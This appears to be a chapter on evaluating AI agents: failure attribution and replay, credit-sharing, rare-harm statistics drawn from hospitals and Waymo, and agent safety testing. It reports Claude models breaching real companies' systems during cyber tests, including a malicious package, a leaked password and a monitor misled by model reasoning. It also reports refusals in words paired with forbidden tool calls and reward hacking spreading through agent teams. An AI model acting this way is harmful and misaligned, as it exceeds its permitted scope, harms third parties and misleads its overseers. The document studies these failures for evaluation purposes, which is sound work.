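Developers usually look for the cause of a failure by reading the trajectory. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. Its Who&When data set contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and the step responsible, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

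"Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" defines the *decisive error* as the earliest step where a correct action, followed by suitable later steps, would have turned the failure into a success. At best, the language models of the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

The first visible error is often not what caused the failure. Suppose the airline's agent finds two bookings under the same surname and opens the wrong one. No error appears until six steps later, when the payment tool rejects the traveller's card because it isn't in the other customer's profile. An early error message can also be harmless, as in the many successful CORE-Bench runs that contained one.

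The earliest decisive error may not be the best one to fix. Suppose one of an airline's agents retrieves an outdated policy and another approves the answer without checking the date. Correcting either step would prevent the failure. The Who&When rule attributes the failure to the agent that retrieved the policy, because its error came first. But the airline might do better to fix the approval step, which could then catch other mistakes too.

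Another approach is to sort failures into types. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read 150 trajectories closely and found 14 types in three groups, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. Their taxonomy, MAST, is fairly easy to apply consistently. Human experts agreed with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a language model matched their labels 94% of the time, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026).

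Two readers can agree that a run contains a checking failure without knowing whether it caused the bad result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that checking failures are also frequent in MAST's successful runs. They argue that reading a finished transcript is not enough to tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it.

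Researchers have since built data sets of failures with known causes by inserting the errors themselves. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run if it then failed. Inserted errors can be easy to recognise from the wording of a single step, without tracing what caused the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program that read each step without the earlier ones. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of a text-game agent and in 95% of runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read whole runs of the text-game agent and found the faulty step in 56 to 59% of them.

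In the text-game runs, the researchers' method of inserting an error also made the agent's written reasoning stop right after it. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning without moving the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points, while the untrained models they tested lost at most 9.

Another data set, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. On the released mix, the word-counting program and GPT-4.1 tie:

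| Share of failures located | Word-counting program | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% | 63.9% |
| Natural failures (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| All failures (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% |

An airline has only natural failures, so the middle row matters most to it. The two kinds of failure came from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the gap. A tool that finds the right step in about 55% of natural failures can suggest where to look first, but it can't establish which step caused the failure. On the original Who&When failures, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method had the highest step accuracy of those it compared, but every method was markedly better at finding the responsible agent than the responsible step.

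### Replaying a run with one step changed

A developer can test whether a particular step caused a failure by restoring the system to its state just before that step, changing the step and letting the agent continue. Rerunning the whole task is less informative because the new run may differ for unrelated reasons.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to score how well 13 language models diagnose agent failures. The researchers collected 62 failed runs from agents that issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued from the replacement action five times. As a placebo, the researchers also replayed the agent's own action at the same step five times, and they counted only the difference in success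 between the replacement and the placebo.

The placebo is needed because agents often recover on a second try. When the researchers resumed runs from randomly chosen steps without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded. The best diagnostician, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

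One run of 44 steps shows how hard it is to name a single cause. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the right refunds, but its email to the customer lacked required content. The diagnosticians proposed these changes:

| Step | Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one particular order (2 models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
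| 34 | Look up a different order (1 model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 (1 model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Rewrite the email (9 models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Rewriting the email worked best, but looking up an order nine steps earlier also helped. The larger refund did harm because it replaced a correct payment with a wrong one. In the placebo at step 42, the agent repeated its correct refund and then wrote a new email. It succeeded three times out of five, so the faulty email was probably partly due to chance.

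How often a diagnostician agreed with the others about the faulty step poorly predicted how well it could repair the failure. GPT-6 Astra picked the same step as most other models on 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any diagnostician, but ranked eighth at repair. A diagnostician can also repair a failure without fully understanding it. In 17 cases, the agent had never opened an image it needed, and even a diagnostician that couldn't read images could help by getting it to open the image.

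Replay differs from the test in Who&When, where experts assumed that everything after the corrected step went well. In a replay, the same agent continues from the corrected step and can make another mistake. If a run contains two unrelated errors, each enough to make it fail, correcting one will not prevent the failure, so the corrected error may wrongly appear not to matter.

A replay must also restore the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grades were the same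 throughout, so a developer who compared only the grades, or only the copies with one another, would have missed the problem. Exact replay may be impossible when a model runs on another company's servers, in which case the developer has to compare averages over many continuations.

Correcting a step in the transcript does not undo its effects. Suppose the airline's agent cancelled the wrong booking at step 5. If the developer removes that step from the transcript but leaves the booking cancelled, the replay starts from a situation that could never have occurred. The developer has to restore the booking as well, or start the replay before the cancellation.

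An agent's earlier work can cause many of its later failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each bug from a correct copy of the software, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier work. By that study's estimate, the inherited state accounted for 48% of the later failures. An evaluator who read only the later sessions might have blamed those failures on a lack of skill at fixing the current bug.

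### Dividing credit between a model and a harness

Even perfect experiments may not determine how much of a result to attribute to each part. Suppose an airline's agent succeeds on 50% of requests. A new model alone raises this to 56%, a new harness alone to 60%, and both together to 78%. The new model adds 6 points with the old harness but 18 with the new one. The new harness adds 10 points with the old model and 22 with the new one.

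Shapley values, a method from game theory, average these gains over every order in which the airline could have made the changes. For a system of $n$ parts, where $N$ is the set of all parts and $v(S)$ is the success rate after upgrading only the parts in $S$, the credit for part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

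With two parts, the sum reduces to a simple average:

$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \frac{6+18}{2} = 12 \qquad \phi_{\text{harness}} = \frac{10+22}{2} = 16$$

The two credits add up to the whole gain of 28 points. Alone, the changes are worth 6 and 10 points, and the other 12 appear only when the airline makes both. The Shapley formula gives half of these 12 points to each part. This convention is reasonable because it treats the parts alike and divides the whole gain between them, but no experiment could show that six of the 12 points are actually due to the model.

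The airline also can't decide whether to buy the model from the 12-point figure, because the model adds 6 points with the old harness and 18 with the new one. The CORE-Bench scores are a more extreme case. From a baseline of Claude Opus 4.1 in the leaderboard's harness, switching either the model or the harness alone lowered the score by 9 points, while switching both raised it by 27. The Shapley credit is therefore +13.5 points for each change.

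The method requires many tests as the number of parts grows, since five parts already have 32 combinations. It can also divide credit among the steps of a run. Canale and Soulis cite one such method, Causal Agent Replay, which its developer has so far validated only on synthetic models.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity-test incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model had to find a hidden piece of information on the computers of a made-up company. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left internet access open.

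Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did the same after accidentally making its target unreachable.

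In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, it had replayed parts of those runs with different evidence, instructions and models, and no longer held that view. The replays let investigators examine the configuration, the instructions and the models' judgement separately.

**Configuration.** Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. This is almost certainly right, since the models couldn't have attacked systems they couldn't reach. A broken quit command also contributed. The Opus 4.6 version tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, the model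 always quit within four turns of finding its target gone.

**Instructions.** The prompts included a false statement that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. The effect of adding the missing information varied by model. Opus 4.7 identified the company it had reached as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, it accessed or attacked the company's site 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%). A banner on the site prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless page views. A note from the operator cut it to zero.

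With Mythos 5, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the attack in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a correct instruction at the start might have lost its effect long before the attack. Anthropic did not test this directly.

**Judgement.** Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged only about 1% to be real. Stronger signs that the target was real did not make the model less likely to go ahead, though they made it much more likely to write that the target might be real. At the point where it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which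 it wrote this rose from about 11% to 88%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Replacing the model while keeping the situation fixed tests judgement more directly. At the same decision point, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. But at the key moment of the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. Judgement clearly affected what happened, though how much depended on the situation as well as the model.

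These replays have limits. Each model in the comparison continued another model's run for only one turn, and other replays used a language model to simulate the computers under attack. Anthropic was also investigating itself, though it has given METR access to the transcripts and staff for an independent inquiry.

Anthropic's change of mind between July and September shows the danger of taking a model's written reasoning at face value. In July, Anthropic had relied on that reasoning to conclude what the models believed. One of its automated monitors had a similar problem, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Anthropic had also praised the research model in July for stopping once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

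If isolation, clear instructions and better judgement would each have prevented an incident, Shapley values would assign a third of the blame to the lack of each. Anthropic had also left out its usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and believes they would have blocked the attacks. Counting the missing safeguards as a fourth failing cuts each share to a quarter, although nothing about the incident has changed. The replays are more useful for deciding what to repair, because they test whether a particular change would have stopped a particular model.

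Isolation protects against any model that can't break out, but only when testers intend to isolate it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so closing an accidental connection would not have prevented the incident.

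The model's poor judgement can also be traced to its training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that it could not legitimately complete, where the right response was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now considers removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

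## Rare, delayed and noisy outcomes

Replaying a run can help explain why a harm happened, but an evaluator has to count harms among many customers to find out whether a new version of an agent causes harm less often than the old one. The worst harms are usually rare, so the count may require more customers than the company has.

### Sample sizes for steps and for harms

Suppose the airline compares two versions of its agent, and the event it is counting occurs at rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number of conversations it needs with each version is

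$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of finding a difference when none exists, and $1-\beta$, the *power*, is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Campbell, Julious and Altman (1995), in *Estimating sample sizes for binary, ordered categorical, and continuous outcomes*, outline calculations of this kind for medical researchers. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

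The airline needs about 350 conversations with each version to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of conversations with a proper identity check, but about 35,000 to detect a fall in the rate of harm from 1.0% to 0.8%. The second difference is 50 times smaller, which by itself would multiply the sample by 2,500, but counts of rare events vary less, so the factor is only about 100. For rarer harms, detecting a 20% reduction takes roughly $350/p_1$ conversations per version, or 3.5 million if the harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

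An improvement that is easy to detect in an agent's steps can be much harder to detect in its outcomes. Suppose one caller in 500 is an impostor, who gets into someone else's booking whenever the agent skips the identity check. Raising the share of checked callers from 60% to 70% would cut break-ins from 8 to 6 per 10,000 conversations. The airline would need 350 conversations per version to confirm the increase in checks, but about 275,000 to confirm the drop in break-ins.

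Noise increases the sample needed to detect a difference between versions. If the airline measures harm by complaints, and another 2% of customers complain about things the agent didn't cause, such as lost luggage, the rates to compare become 3.0% and 2.8% instead of 1.0% and 0.8%. The required sample then grows from 35,000 to about 110,000 per version.

Delays can also make error figures out of date. If customers notice a wrong refund only when their card statement arrives a month later, and the airline changes its model every month, its error figures always describe a model it no longer uses. Counting errors sooner would make the newest model look safer than it is, because customers would not yet have noticed some of its errors.

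### Deaths after heart attacks and operations

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, compared process and outcome measures for heart-attack care. They imagined two hospitals that each admit 450 heart-attack patients a year and differ only in their use of four treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs. Hospital A never uses them, and 30% of its patients die. Full use would reduce the death rate to 14%. They then calculated how much data it would take to detect that hospital B was doing better.

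| Death rate at hospital B | Data needed if comparing deaths | Data needed if comparing treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |
| 25% | 3 years | 27 patients per hospital, or about 3 weeks |
| 21% | 1 year | 12 patients per hospital, or under 2 weeks |

The difference in the top row is clinically important. It amounts to one life saved per 100 patients, twice the benefit estimated in a large trial of giving beta blockers early.

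The example favors process measures because hospital A uses none of the treatments, so any use at hospital B stands out. Suppose instead that A treats 50% of its patients properly and B treats 56%, which again makes a difference of one death per 100 patients. By the formula above, comparing treatment would take about 1,000 patients per hospital, or more than two years, and comparing deaths would take almost 60 years. Comparing deaths now takes about 27 times as much data as comparing treatment, down from about 220 times in the original example.

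An audit of four treatments also misses anything else that keeps patients alive. Mant and Hicks give the skill of the cardiac arrest team as an example, and say that death rates become more useful if such factors matter a lot.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with surgery. In *JAMA* in 2004, Dimick and colleagues examined seven operations for which a US federal agency had recommended death rates as a measure of quality. They calculated how many patients a hospital would need to detect a doubled death rate. Heart bypass surgery was the only operation for which most hospitals had enough patients. A hospital needed 219 bypass operations but 2,668 hip replacements, because so few hip patients die. Fewer than 1% of hospitals did that many hip replacements.

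Even a hospital with no deaths may not be especially safe. MDedge's *hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes another study by Dimick's group, on hospitals that had reported no deaths for a given operation. Their later death rates were close to those of other hospitals for repairs of the aorta (6.3% against 5.8%) and higher for pancreatic cancer surgery (11.2% against 8.7%). These hospitals operated on fewer patients, which makes it more likely that they had no deaths by chance. If each patient has an 8.7% risk of dying, a hospital with 20 patients has a 16% chance of losing none.

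### The rule of three

An agent that has never caused harm raises the same question. If each of $n$ independent runs has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 harmless conversations, the airline can rule out a rate above 1 in 100. Ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations. If one of them causes harm, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the airline needs about 470,000 conversations to support the same claim. These figures assume the airline notices every harm. If it notices only half of them, the upper limit on the rate doubles.

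Dependence between runs can weaken the limit much more. Take a test suite of 3,000 requests, each run 100 times. If the agent always handles a given request the same way, the 300,000 runs are worth only 3,000, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. Repeated attempts usually resemble each other without being identical, as GPT-4o's did on τ-bench. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

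where $m$ is the number of runs per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 300,000 runs are worth about 27,500, and the limit is roughly 1 in 9,000. *Sample size considerations in observational health care quality studies* treats a related problem, that of patients grouped within the same hospital.

Real conversations can be dependent too. When a storm grounds every flight, thousands of customers ask for the same thing on the same day, so a year of traffic may contain only two or three independent tests of how the agent handles a storm.

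Updating the agent restarts the count of conversations unless the airline assumes that the new version is as safe as the old one. Suppose the agent handles 30,000 conversations a month, is updated monthly, and causes no harm for ten months. Those 300,000 conversations put an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the *average* rate of harm across the ten versions. But they are also compatible with nine perfectly safe versions followed by a current version that causes harm once in 10,000 conversations.

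### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how much data it can take to measure a rare outcome. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Google's fleet had driven only 1.3 million miles at the time. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the exact form of the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

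Showing that the cars were safer would take longer still. If their true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common, 161 million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

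Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences it publishes between the two.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
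| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The evidence came sooner than the 500-year figure suggests because the fleet grew, injuries are more common than deaths, and the difference was large. If Waymo's rate of fatal accidents were also 82% below the national death rate, the company would need about 435 million miles for a nearly 80% chance of showing that its cars were safer than human drivers on this measure. Detecting a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles.

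Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its total mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it uses a national death rate that includes freeways. Some kinds of crash are also too rare to judge. For example, Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and that difference could be due to chance.

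Waymo analysed its own record, but it used public crash reports that others can check. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

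In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of those three cities, at 90%. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Both support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often, but the size of the advantage depends on which crashes the analysts count and which human drivers they compare against.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

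On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

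These incidents don't contradict Waymo's crash figures, because none of them involved a crash. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles, so an 82% reduction on city streets is weak evidence about a construction zone on a freeway. The regulator had to decide based on what the cars did, since the alternative was to wait for someone to get hurt.

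Its decision is easy to defend, but it rested on a judgment about how often driving into a construction zone ends in a crash. Human drivers enter construction zones too, and without a comparable rate for humans, the incidents don't show whether Waymo's cars are worse. The fault did recur, though, and because the fleet ran shared software, it could happen again wherever those cars met similar roadworks.

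### Near misses and minor harms

Near misses and minor harms are more common than serious harms, so an evaluator can learn from them sooner. If there are 100 near misses for every serious harm, detecting a given percentage reduction in near misses takes roughly a hundredth of the data needed to detect the same reduction in serious harms. Using these events to estimate a change in serious harm assumes that the ratio of serious harms to these events stays the same when the system changes.

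Waymo's figures allow a rough test of this assumption. Among human drivers, about 6% of injury crashes involved a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The minor crashes correctly indicated a benefit but understated it. In another system, minor failures could overstate the benefit, for example if an agent stopped making small billing mistakes but still occasionally emptied a customer's account. A near-miss count is a surrogate endpoint and needs the same validation as any other.

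The mix of events can also change. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. An evaluator who counted only rear-end collisions because they were common would have seriously underestimated the improvement.

Counts of near misses also depend on people reporting them. If the airline encourages its staff to report every wrong refund they catch in time, the number of reports may rise even as the agent gets safer.

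### Deliberately difficult tests

Testers can also create the rare situation on purpose. The rate of harm in ordinary use is

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{harm}\mid s)$$

where $s$ runs over the kinds of situation the agent meets. Suppose testers pose as impostors 300 times, in independent attempts, and never get through. By the rule of three, at most 1% of such attempts would succeed. If one real caller in 500 is an impostor, break-ins occur in at most 1 in 50,000 conversations. Establishing the same limit from ordinary traffic would take 150,000 conversations, and the airline would have to notice every break-in.

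This calculation assumes that the testers know how common each situation is and that their impostors are as skilled as real ones. If one caller in 100 is an impostor, the limit rises to 1 in 10,000. Fraudsters also adapt and call more often once a trick works. The estimate leaves out any harm from situations that nobody thought to include.

People may also behave differently when difficult cases are common, which may partly explain why computer-aided mammography looked better in reader studies than in ordinary screening.

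### Simulation

Simulation lets evaluators test cases that would be dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is better evidence about deaths than Waymo's mileage can yet provide, but it assumes that the simulated cars and people behave like real ones and that the fatal crashes of driverless cars will resemble those of human drivers. Humans caused every crash in the set, so the test could not include a mistake that only software would make.

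People are probably harder to simulate accurately than cars. In Bean and colleagues' chatbot study, a language model playing the patient did far better than the real participants, so a hospital relying on the simulation would have badly overestimated how well patients would do. The error may be even larger for rare harms, which often begin when a customer does something unusual.

### Pooling across deployments

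If one company supplies the same agent to 50 airlines, the airlines could combine their records and reach 300,000 conversations much sooner. The pooled rate of harm is useful only if the rate is similar across airlines, or if the average is at least relevant to the airline making the decision. An airline whose agent can issue refunds without approval would learn little about refund errors from 49 airlines whose agents need approval.

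Waymo pools its results from five metropolitan areas, and Atlanta shows why this is necessary. Waymo's cars had no crashes there involving serious injury or death, a 100% reduction from the human rate. But they had driven only 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. By the rule of three, the upper limit for Waymo's rate is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The evidence that its cars prevent serious injuries in Atlanta therefore comes mostly from other cities.

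Waymo also pools crash data across software versions, because splitting the miles between them would leave too little data on each. A version released last week may have almost no crash record of its own. Waymo approves each release through a separate procedure that covers the car's hardware, driving behaviour and operations, and later uses the crash data to check that procedure. Waymo's good crash record is therefore evidence that the procedure has worked so far. Applying that evidence to the next release assumes the procedure will also catch any faults that release introduces. The construction zones suggest it can miss a fault when the cars start driving on a different kind of road.

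## Safety evaluations of agents

A developer sells one model to thousands of companies, and each company builds it into a different system. To assess the safety of the resulting agents, evaluators can test the model once or test every system that uses it. Researchers disagree about which test deserves more weight, and the answer affects who has to do the testing.

### Model or system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue for evaluating safety at the level of the system. They give the example of a phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model that writes the email doesn't see that page, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. The best defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, are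 outside the model.

Safety engineers reached a similar view by studying accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, and that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the sensors on the lander's legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they could. The sensors and the software each worked as specified, but the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

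The case for testing models is that their abilities and dispositions carry over into every system that uses them. A model that can find security holes has that ability in every harness, even if a poor harness hides some of it. A model that tends to cheat may do so when deployed at a bank, a hospital or an airline. The developer can correct the fault once, whereas most of its customers lack the expertise to find it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run it without the surrounding safeguards. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

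The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and to *reward hacking*, where a model passes the check on its work without doing the task. They also want testers to find out what the newest models would let an attacker do, which partly means testing the models' abilities.

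Much of the remaining dispute depends on whether the model has the information it needs to behave well. The model writing the phishing email lacks this information, but an agent that deletes another team's files to free up disk space could usually have checked whose they were. Agents also see more than the chatbots of 2024 did. For example, an agent that builds the malicious page as well as the email has seen both parts of the attack.

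A model that behaves well in its own tests can still do harm in a particular system. Testing only the full system can also mislead, because the safeguards may be preventing harm that the model would do if they were weaker.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A developer may test whether a model refuses harmful requests in conversation before a company gives it tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether these refusals carry over to tool use. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and law, and made requests that the models should have refused. They compared each model's final message with its tool calls.

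When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. Grading only the final messages would have counted those 211 runs as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused. With a safety reminder in the instructions, this rate ranged from 1% to 31% across the six models.

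The test is strict because in most of the fields, any call to a tool that holds sensitive data counts as forbidden. A model that opened a file, saw what it contained and then refused to share it would count as contradicting itself. With the safety reminder, 76% of the contradictory runs contained just one forbidden call, which fits this pattern. Opening a patient's record without permission is still a breach, but a less serious one than sending the record to someone.

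Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and again with tools available. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate. It refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, so about 39% of all the harmful requests were ones it refused in chat but made an unsafe tool call for when it had tools.

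Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls across all harmful requests, but it used a tool on only 11% of them, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A low rate can mean that a model recognises harmful requests or that it seldom uses tools, so evaluators also need to check whether it completes legitimate tasks.

The prompts used with tools mentioned specific tools by name and the chat prompts did not, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this by naming the tools in some prompts and only the goal in others. The wording made a significant difference for only one of their six models. The models in both studies are now old or small, and newer ones may do better, but the studies give a good reason to test tool calls separately.

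Gupta, Saha and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found an internal signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring it prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

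### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model that behaves well alone can still behave badly in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The design and predictions of each experiment were fixed in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the task was impossible.

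When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect, because the cheats in the file came from real teammates and were therefore more likely to appear on problems that tended to elicit cheating. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid chose what the file contained. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 9% to 86%.

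Luna cheated 44% of the time in a team with no cheat in view, compared with 7% alone. The main reason seems to be a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. A single-agent test using the real system's instructions could have found this problem.

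A test of one agent misses the copying because the agent never sees anyone else's work. It measures how often an agent cheats on its own, but once a cheat is in the shared file, the team's behaviour depends mostly on how often agents copy. If each agent cheats alone with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a team of $n$ starts with at least one cheat is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 69%. If the check accepts the cheat and the other agents can see it, most of the team may cheat in the next round. Evaluators can detect this with a single agent by giving it a file that already contains an accepted cheat, as Vaid did.

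Rejecting the cheats did not fully prevent later cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better when it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the file marked it as accepted.

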